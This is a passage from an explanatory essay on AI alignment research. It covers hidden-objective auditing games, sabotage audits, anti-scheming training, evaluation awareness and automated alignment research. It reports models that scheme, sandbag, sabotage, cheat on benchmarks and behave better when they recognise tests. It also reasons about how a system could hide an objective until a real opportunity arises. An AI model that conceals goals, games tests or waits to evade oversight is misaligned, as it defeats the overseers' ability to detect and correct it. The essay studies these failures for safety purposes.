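The risks need not be equal. Let p₁ be the risk at the first try, p₂ the risk at the second for those who survive the first, and so on. The chance of surviving all of them is

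(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), this product is never larger than e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)). If the sum of the risks grows without limit, the chance of survival therefore falls towards zero. Over an endless series of tries, it stays above zero only if the sum is finite and no single try is certain to fail. If the sum is less than 1, the chance of survival is at least 1 minus the sum.

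Steady improvement is therefore not always fast enough. Suppose the first try carries a 10 percent risk and the second 5 percent. If the risk keeps halving, the risks add up to 20 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is about 81 percent. If the third try instead carries a third of the first risk, the fourth a quarter and so on, each try is still safer than the last, but the sum of the risks grows without limit. The chance of survival is about 47 percent after 1,000 tries and 24 percent after a million, and it keeps falling.

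How far this applies to AI depends on whether the series ends. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that intelligence would keep improving long after the first superintelligence, with each generation of systems building the next, and that every generation would have to avoid building a bad successor. Marks expects the danger to recur for only a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happens or people have an AI they can trust to handle the rest. Kokotajlo also thinks that superhuman systems would eventually find an alignment method that works for every later generation. In that case, the total risk depends on the few rounds before they find it.

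The chance of surviving many tries also changes if the 1 percent risk reflects ignorance, as in Carlsmith's example of developers who don't know whether a system is faking. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy, with no risk at any try, and an even chance that it is hard, with a 2 percent risk at each try. The risk at the first try is still 1 percent. But the chance of surviving 50 tries is now about 68 percent, and the chance of surviving 500 is about 50 percent, compared with 0.7 percent if each try carried an independent 1 percent risk. Each safe try is evidence that alignment is easy, so the expected risk at the next try falls. This offers little reassurance before the first try, because there is still an even chance that alignment is hard, in which case almost nobody would survive a long series.

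### Learning when errors are permanent

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask whether a learner can avoid catastrophe without first experiencing one. They define a catastrophe as any error that cannot be repaired, which could be a medical error or a disaster for humanity. In each situation, the learner chooses an action that has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances, as in the calculation above. The learner never finds out what the chances were, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how close it came.

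In Plaut and colleagues' work on irreversible choices, the learner can ask a mentor less and less often. The safety gap between learner and mentor must shrink towards zero over the whole series of decisions, not just on average per decision.

Plaut and his co-authors first prove that this goal is impossible in general. In the worst case, any learner that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. An example with invented numbers follows the logic of the proof. A learner will make a million decisions, each between two actions, spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation. The right choice in one kind gives no clue to the right choice in another. If the learner asks the mentor 1,000 times, it learns about at most 1,000 kinds of situation and has to guess in the other 9,000, which account for 900,000 decisions. About half of those guesses,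 or 450,000, will be wrong. If each mistake has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner's chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

They then show that the learner can succeed under two conditions. One is that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a family of rules that a learner could pick up by ordinary trial and error if mistakes were harmless. The other, which they call *local generalisation*, is that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x is the current situation, x′ an earlier one and ‖x − x′‖ the distance between them, then taking the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

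L × ‖x − x′‖,

where L is a fixed number. This is a precise version of transfer.

Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows one of the rules with high weight. Before acting, it checks how far the current situation is from any earlier one in which the mentor chose the same action, and it asks the mentor if the distance is too great. It also occasionally asks at random. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check confines the remaining ones to familiar situations, where they can do only a little harm.

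The guarantee is strong only when a few numbers are enough to describe a situation. If each situation has n numerical features and the learner makes T decisions, the gap in safety between learner and mentor shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one feature and a million decisions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds give a gap of 0.01 and about 100,000 questions. With ten features, they give a gap of about 0.5 and 720,000 questions, so the learner would ask the mentor about most of its decisions and the bound on the gap would guarantee little. A real learner might do better than the bound, but an advanced AI system would face situations with far more than ten features.

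The proofs don't address how similar a weak AI system is to one that could take over, so they cannot settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Marks. They do show why it matters, because without an assumption like local generalisation the learner would have to make no mistakes at all, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove is impossible even in fairly favourable settings. The proofs also assume a learner that asks for help whenever the algorithm requires it, whereas Yudkowsky is worried about systems that would rather not be corrected.

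A mentor may not exist, since no human has ever supervised a superintelligence. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but may decline to act. Such a learner can learn safely by acting only in situations close enough to familiar ones that an error could not be catastrophic. If every situation is far from anything familiar, however, the learner cannot explore safely, so it cannot reliably find out which actions would be worth taking. Plaut and his co-authors had earlier suggested that if nobody can act as an almost perfectly safe mentor for some high-stakes use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use.

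## Concealed failures: searching a model for a hidden objective

Unlike the learners in Plaut's proofs, an AI system might hide from its overseers that something is wrong. They would see the same good behaviour as they would from a system with nothing to hide.

### Passive hiding and active concealment

In active concealment the system itself intends to deceive, whereas in passive hiding, as with the executive's dashboard, nobody does. This difference affects how a developer can find the problem.

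A developer can often expose passive hiding with a measure that played no part in training. The executive could phone some customers and learn about the failures, because the software fails whether or not anyone checks. Likewise, users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy because the model flattered people whether or not anyone was checking. A new measure may not expose active concealment, because the system may recognise that it is being tested.

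Training could also teach a model to conceal its failures. If developers penalise a model whenever it admits to breaking a rule, it may stop breaking rules, stop admitting it, or learn more generally to keep its overseers ignorant. All three outcomes could look alike on the developers' own tests. Errors that nobody can recognise as errors are a separate problem, because they go unnoticed even when the model conceals nothing.

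### What a clean record is worth

A developer who has run no tests at least knows that the question is open. One whose tests a deceptive model has passed may believe that it is closed. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how misleading this can be. For a model that passes a test, it gives

odds of deception after = odds before × P(pass, if deceptive) / P(pass, if honest).

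Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is deceptive, or odds of 1 to 9. An honest model passes each test 99 percent of the time and fails the rest through ordinary mistakes. If a deceptive model also passes 99 percent of the time, the fraction is 1, so the chance of deception stays at 10 percent however many tests the model passes.

A small, steady slip rate is enough to restore corrective feedback. If the deceptive model passes only 94 percent of the time, fifty straight passes multiply the odds of deception by (0.94/0.99)^50, or about 0.075, and the chance of deception falls to about 0.8 percent.

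| How often a deceptive model passes | Chance of deception after 50 straight passes |
|---|---|
| 94% | 0.8% |
| 98% | 6.3% |
| 99% (the same as an honest model) | 10% |
| 99.9% | 15% |

In the last row the deceptive model is more careful than an honest one, so a spotless record counts slightly against it.

Developers don't know which row applies. One who assumes 94 percent when the truth is 99 percent will estimate the chance of deception at 0.8 percent instead of 10 percent, and may then give the model more freedom. This is why concealment is worse than silence. To measure how often a deceptive model would pass a particular test, researchers need models they already know to be deceptive.

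### The auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic built one and asked four teams of its researchers to investigate it. The model's hidden objective was to please *reward models*, the programs that stand in for human raters during RLHF, by exploiting their mistakes. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the game's designers planted the objective:

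1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for answers that recommend films or urge people to vote.
2. They trained it to exploit these biases in its own answers.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective when people tried to make it confess.

One of the supposed biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers in which a model admits that flaws in training may have affected its behaviour, so keeping the objective secret helped the model pursue it.

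According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective without being told what it was. Three teams had the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

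This suggests that outside testers who see only a model's replies are poorly placed to find a hidden objective. But only one team had such limited access, so its failure might be partly due to low skill or bad luck. It also lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

Sheshadri and colleagues later built a public copy of the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. When researchers had the original continue a text describing an assistant's odd behaviour, instead of addressing it as an assistant, 11.4 percent of its continuations revealed something about the biases. The copy's continuations revealed almost nothing, and an automated questioner almost never got the copy to disclose its hidden objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

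Looking inside the copy was more promising. The researchers found a *feature*, a pattern of activity inside the model, that appeared both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents. But the same feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and they ran no new game, so they don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

### What a planted objective can prove

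The game shows that a model can pursue an objective that ordinary conversation does not reveal, and that people with enough access can sometimes find it. Like the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, it cannot show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Planting the objective may also have made the search easier. The training data included documents that described the biases the model exploited, so a team with a sample of the data could have found them. If an objective arose by accident during training, no document would describe it.

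In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator did better on models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than on models that had learned it from examples of it. Stronger training against confession also made the audits harder. An investigator's score on planted behaviours therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted them.

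*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* mentions two practical limits on human auditing. People who have played an auditing game know the answer and can't play it again, and there are too few expert auditors for meaningful statistics. Automated auditors would solve both problems. But no auditor, human or automated, can easily show that an audit of an ordinary model has caught everything, because nobody knows beforehand what there is to find.

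### An audit with innocent models

If every model in an auditing game is harmful, an auditor can do very well by suspecting all of them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) guarded against this by including two harmless versions of Claude alongside three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to read the results and judge each model.

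The human auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for the harmless models. The agent alone would have exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left this out when it summarised thousands of them, many of which contained unimportant erratic behaviour. The auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. So testers can record evidence of a failure without anyone noticing it.

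The experiment tested only saboteurs that nobody had trained to hide. Treutlein and colleagues consider this its main limitation and suggest testing saboteurs that recognise audits. One of their saboteurs came close to recognising a test in which an employee pressed it to release another AI model without permission. It refused, and anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as a pass. But in its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and the possibility that this was a test, in which case refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later.

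### Training against scheming

AI researchers call it *scheming* when a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an attempt to train models not to scheme. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers measured *covert actions*, which include lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They trained the models to consult a written set of rules, such as "no covert actions", before acting, and then tested them in more than 180 environments, most of which were unlike those used in training.

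| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Taken at face value, the training removed about 97 percent of the covert actions. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the training made such remarks more explicit. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and less common when they added some. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

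Suppose the training changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and o3 never acts covertly once it has recognised one. For the rate of covert action to fall from 13.0 to 0.4 percent, the share of tests that o3 failed to recognise would have to shrink about 32-fold. That is a very large change, so the training probably also made the model more honest, unless these environments were unusually easy to recognise. The figures cannot show how much of the gain would survive in real use.

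The researchers write that a remedy may either eliminate scheming or teach the model to conceal it better, and that "both outcomes look the same from the outside", as quoted in eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*. They also gave a model the goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5" and then applied their anti-scheming training. The sabotage disappeared from ordinary tests but returned under prompts designed to provoke it. When they took a model that had learned the rules and trained it further for performance alone, its covert actions increased again. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, Apollo said that the method as studied would not be enough for future models.

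### Does the model know it is a test?

The value of a safety test now depends partly on whether the model recognises it as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were tests. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

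Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations when asked. They did not study whether models think about testing unprompted, or act differently if they do. The real conversations they used came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

Developers usually look for unprompted recognition by searching a model's written reasoning. AISI's tests of two successive Claude models show how badly this can mislead. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the figures:

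| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Evaluation awareness appeared to fall almost fivefold when measured by unprompted remarks, but more than tripled when measured by asking the model. The question may have led Opus 4.6 to notice something it had missed during the test, so the 45.5 percent may overstate what it knew at the time. Still, the drop in remarks is no evidence that awareness fell.

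If a model does not write down what it has noticed, researchers might still read it from the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that a simple classifier could separate tests from real prompts in all six open-weight models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each network. But a grader found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies. The internal signal was also a poor predictor of which replies would show evaluation awareness.

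Donnelly and colleagues examined whether such methods can be trusted on a particular conversation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The symbol showed the researchers what the model had concluded. They then used three kinds of interpretability method to predict from the model's internal activity whether the symbol would appear, without using any information about what the symbol meant. The best version of each method had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance. On one of the four sets, no method clearly beat chance.

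This was meant to be an easy case, since the model relied on obvious clues such as exam-style formats. It was also artificial. The symbol appeared on nearly all questions in some knowledge tests but rarely on safety tests, so the results may not carry over to a model that recognises a safety test by its purpose. Even so, they mean that developers should not treat a detector's failure to find awareness as proof that a model doesn't know it is being tested.

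Researchers also disagree about how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made harmful actions more likely in some cases. In Claude Opus 4.6, the same kind of intervention modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly helping with misuse, and had little effect elsewhere, according to passages from Anthropic's report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic's innocent explanation is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, the model would do the same with real users, and suppressing the habit would make it look worse than it is.

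*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias under study. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved almost the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

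Current models often recognise when they are being tested, but only sometimes behave differently because of it. That is reassuring about their average behaviour, but an average reveals little about a model that would behave differently only once, when it mattered. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words.

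### Bumpers, and what repetition selects for

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay that gives its author's own view, proposes accepting this uncertainty. It compares aligning a model to bowling with bumpers, which keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model and audit it with many largely independent methods, including interpretability, tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If a warning sign appeared, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again, until no warning signs remained.

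In an early example from the essay, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed the model cheating on coding tasks. Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

Wentworth had warned against something very close to this in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He thinks one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail is that an organisation sees problems, tries to train them away without addressing their causes, and ends up "training the problems to no longer be easily noticeable". The essay accepts that each pass through the loop applies a little selection pressure against the tests, and that a model that passes only after many attempts may have learned to evade them.

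A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose a model has a visible fault, and each round of repair has some chance of removing the cause and some chance of removing only the sign. Otherwise the fault stays visible and the developers try again. If r is the chance of removing the cause and h the chance of merely hiding it, the loop ends with a hidden fault with probability

h / (r + h).

| Invented case | r | h | Average number of rounds | Chance that the fault is still there |
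|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers find and fix causes | 45% | 5% | 2 | 10% |
| Causes are hard to find | 5% | 5% | 10 | 50% |
| Developers train directly against the test | 5% | 45% | 2 | 90% |

The outcome depends on the ratio of r to h. If the causes are hard to find, the loop runs longer, and a developer who needed ten rounds has reason to suspect the result. A short loop is not reassuring by itself, because training directly against the test also makes the warning signs disappear quickly. The essay therefore requires repairs to treat the cause "rather than simply masking the first symptoms".

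Its other safeguard is to use varied tests. If six tests each independently miss a fault 30 percent of the time, all six miss it about once in 1,400 cases. But if there is a 5 percent chance that one thing defeats them all, such as the model recognising every audit, the chance of missing the fault is about 5 percent however many similar tests the developer adds. The essay predicts that a well-made set of bumpers might survive thousands of rounds, and that two or three poor ones might fail after a handful, but gives no measurements to support either number.

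The essay does cite experience, reporting that Anthropic had at the time seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This evidence is limited, because a fault that escaped every test would not have been counted. The essay also proposes that researchers who know all the bumpers build misaligned models that try to get past them. A model that got past would expose a weakness, but stopping every model would be only indirect evidence of safety, since the researchers can try only a few of the possible misaligned models.

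### Waiting for a real opportunity

The simplest way for a system to hide its objective, and the one that would do most to defeat testing, is to behave well everywhere until it has a real chance to get what it wants. The saboteur that refused to release a model and Yudkowsky's borrower with the ten dollars both reason a little like this.

Larger samples don't solve the problem, because the 3/n rule applies only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the system recognises tests and never misbehaves in one, even three million clean results show only how it behaves in tests. Such a system belongs in the row of the Bayes table where passing leaves the probability unchanged.

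Watching a model for longer doesn't solve the problem of hidden objectives either. Researchers eventually found lead in people's bodies because it built up over years. A system that is waiting for an opportunity does useful work and no harm in the meantime, so it builds up only a good record, which gives people a reason to give it more responsibility. The observation period can therefore create the opportunity it was supposed to guard against. If that opportunity is large enough, the system's first bad act is also a terminal failure.

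The strategy is risky for the system, because it has to tell real opportunities from false ones. Even the best model in the study by Li and colleagues rated a random real conversation as more test-like than a random test about one time in nine. If a system mistakes one staged opportunity in 1,000 for a real one and acts on it, testers who stage 3,000 have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. The system could avoid this by acting only when it is almost certain, but then it would miss many real opportunities.

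Realistic tests, such as replays of real conversations, are therefore useful even when they are imperfect. They can catch a careless system, and may deter a careful one that is unsure whether it is being tested. Deterrence doesn't remove the disposition to misbehave, though, so it lasts only as long as the system remains unsure.

### Will clumsy deception come first?

Many researchers expect models' skill at deception to improve gradually, like their skill at attacking networks, so that models that deceive badly appear before models that do it well. They hope developers can study the early ones, find out what caused the behaviour and change their training before a skilled deceiver appears. The bumpers essay relies on a similar expectation. It predicts that its method will stop working on systems much better than humans at reasoning about AI safety, and that warning signs from earlier models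 will help show when that point is near.

The record so far fits this hope fairly well. Before its training, o3 acted covertly in 13 percent of tests, and it sometimes wrote openly about the "watchers" who might be reading its instructions. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5 suggests that the model is aware it is transgressing when it takes reckless or destructive actions on a user's behalf. Researchers could see this awareness in the model's internals, so they can study it even if the model's words do not reveal it.

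But the period when models deceive clumsily helps only if developers use it to remove the causes of deception. As Wentworth argues, a developer who trains away every clumsy sign may be left with a model that shows no signs but has the same disposition. Slips also get harder to find as models become more skilled. If a deceptive model slips in 6 percent of tests, 50 tests are enough to catch it with 95 percent confidence. If its successors slip in 0.6 and then 0.06 percent, the same confidence takes 500 and then 5,000 tests. No number of tests will catch a model that never slips in one.

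The argument also depends on models having a motive to deceive before they are good at it. They might instead become skilled first, since recognising a test draws on general abilities that developers are improving for other reasons, and acquire a motive later. The first deceptive model would then already be good at deception. Li and colleagues found that newer models are better at recognising tests, which fits this possibility, but nobody has yet shown which comes first.

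## Errors nobody recognises: AI systems doing alignment research

*Unrecognised error* is a sixth cause of missing feedback. Errors can be common, do immediate harm, leave everyone alive and be in plain view, yet people can still learn nothing from them because nobody who looks at them can tell that they are errors. Sabotage is different, because an auditor who finds a record of it knows what it is, and the difficulty is in getting to see the record.

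Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a medieval lord who can't tell which of his two AI advisers is wrong. He watches a stranger make gunpowder by running water through dung heaped on a cloth over a hole, then mixing in coal and brimstone. To the lord this looks like a strange ceremony. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and the other says that the ceremony lets people see distant places. However long they argue, the lord lacks the background knowledge to judge their arguments. He could test the powder, but he would be following a recipe he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. A cautious lord would burn just a pinch, but he would think of that only if he already half believed the warning.

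Experts also miss errors in plain view. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that searched 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, more than half of them in mathematics and formulas. Some were trivial, such as wrong cross-references. Of 316 flagged mistakes that were examined, 263 were genuine.

Unrecognised errors matter more as AI systems take over research into their own safety. Two 2026 papers reach quite different conclusions about this, mainly because they cover different kinds of research.

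### Research that a benchmark can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting a model to help with something harmful). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours and see what the other agents had tried.

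The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together and takes a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the rest. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitoring program read their code before each run.

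For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark no agent had worked on. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements held up in almost every comparison under Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents new scenarios and plays them out with the model under test.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the human researchers submitted written proposals and never got a score to improve on, while the AI result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that agents given scores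 and many attempts can beat people given neither.

The researchers excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the program that reviewed proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one cheating method reached the top three for its problem. Claude Opus 4.8 was checking the work of its own copies, so the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating it recognised.

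A score can still reward the wrong thing. When agents had only one benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, their best method achieved 71 percent of the possible improvement on it. The same method achieved 2 percent on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, the methods that did best on one benchmark often made the model refuse harmless requests as well. Chen and colleagues caught this because they had thought to test for excessive refusal.

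Their check on general ability also missed a decline. The reported method made the model worse at following detailed instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check passed all ten because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

The version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's blog says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. That is true of each fix, but people chose the benchmarks, after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate. Human judgement therefore moves to an earlier stage, where there are fewer decisions and more time to make them.

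### Research with no score

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider research that no benchmark can settle. They assume that the AI agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that it could still go badly wrong:

1. A company uses each generation of AI agents to study whether the next one is safe. The final product is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
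2. Much of this work is *fuzzy*, meaning that there is no clear test of a good answer and experts may reasonably disagree. Proving a theorem is not fuzzy, but deciding what an experiment implies is.
3. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. On others their judgement is systematically wrong, and alignment depends on several tasks of this kind.
4. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AI agents do it.
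5. Errors by AI agents will be harder to spot than errors by people.
6. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. In alignment, an error could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds it.
7. The agents must therefore do these tasks well the first time. Training them on human approval will not achieve this, because people approve the errors too.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for step 5. Training on human approval leads to passive hiding. AI mistakes may look unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. AI agents will also produce more research than people can read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

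They stress two tasks in step 3. Nobody can safely put a dangerous system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to judge how much substitutes such as honesty tests reveal. Someone also has to combine many results that share assumptions, which can go wrong even if every result is correct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is scheming. Ten studies test for this. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02 percent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work. There is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false, in which case a scheming model passes every study. Ten passes then leave the chance of scheming at about 2.5 percent,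 a hundred times higher. As with the bumpers, adding more studies with a shared assumption would barely help.

Step 5 has the least evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 percent of samples. They accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today. Such figures include only errors that somebody recognised, so they can't show how many went unnoticed.

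Step 6 makes the argument alarming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a medium thought to carry light. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Physicists could be wrong for decades without disaster because nothing dangerous depended on the ether.

The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason for choosing measurable problems, and say their own results may not carry over to open-ended research. How much alignment research can be made measurable remains in dispute. The agents in Chen's study did not have to decide which ten failures mattered, or what an improvement in a small model implies about a much more capable one.

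### Breaking a question into parts

One remedy is to break a question that people can't judge into smaller ones that they can. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for each correct step instead of only for its final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence that this works comes mainly from those two fields, because open-ended work often has no verifiable answer at each step.

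Even when a step can be checked, the check may pass a false claim or a person may carry out the check badly. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often each of these happens. If each happens 10 percent of the time, a false claim survives one round of checking at most 20 percent of the time, and three independent rounds at most 0.8 percent. But nobody knows these rates for a fuzzy question.

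Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the parts will be fuzzy too. One part of a safety assessment might be how relevant an experiment is to the next model, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true for alignment. Combining the answers also brings back the problem of shared assumptions.

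Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the number of results people have to check. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new results, and would be scored on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then check those few results carefully. Bowkis and colleagues have not reported a trial of this.

### Letting two models argue

Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, proposed *debate* with colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI model picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Wentworth's example of the lord is an objection to this, because the lord hears a debate and learns nothing from it.

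In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) put 507 people in roughly the lord's position. The participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, and about half began with a false belief. In the basic version of the experiment, a participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers ran the same test with AI judges.

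| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate therefore gave people some information, unlike a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, and this counts against Wentworth's pessimism. But people still chose wrongly after a debate more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance.

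Debaters can also win by presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that tricks such as jargon and padding shifted people's verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, right or wrong.

A developer who uses debate in training would reward such tricks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model quickly learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

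In early runs, however, the critic learned to write at such length that it won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by limiting it to 150 words. Throughout, they could compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers. A developer using debate on questions without known answers would find it much harder to tell a good critic from a long-winded one.

More capable debaters may make the judge's task harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

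### Planting errors and reusing old questions

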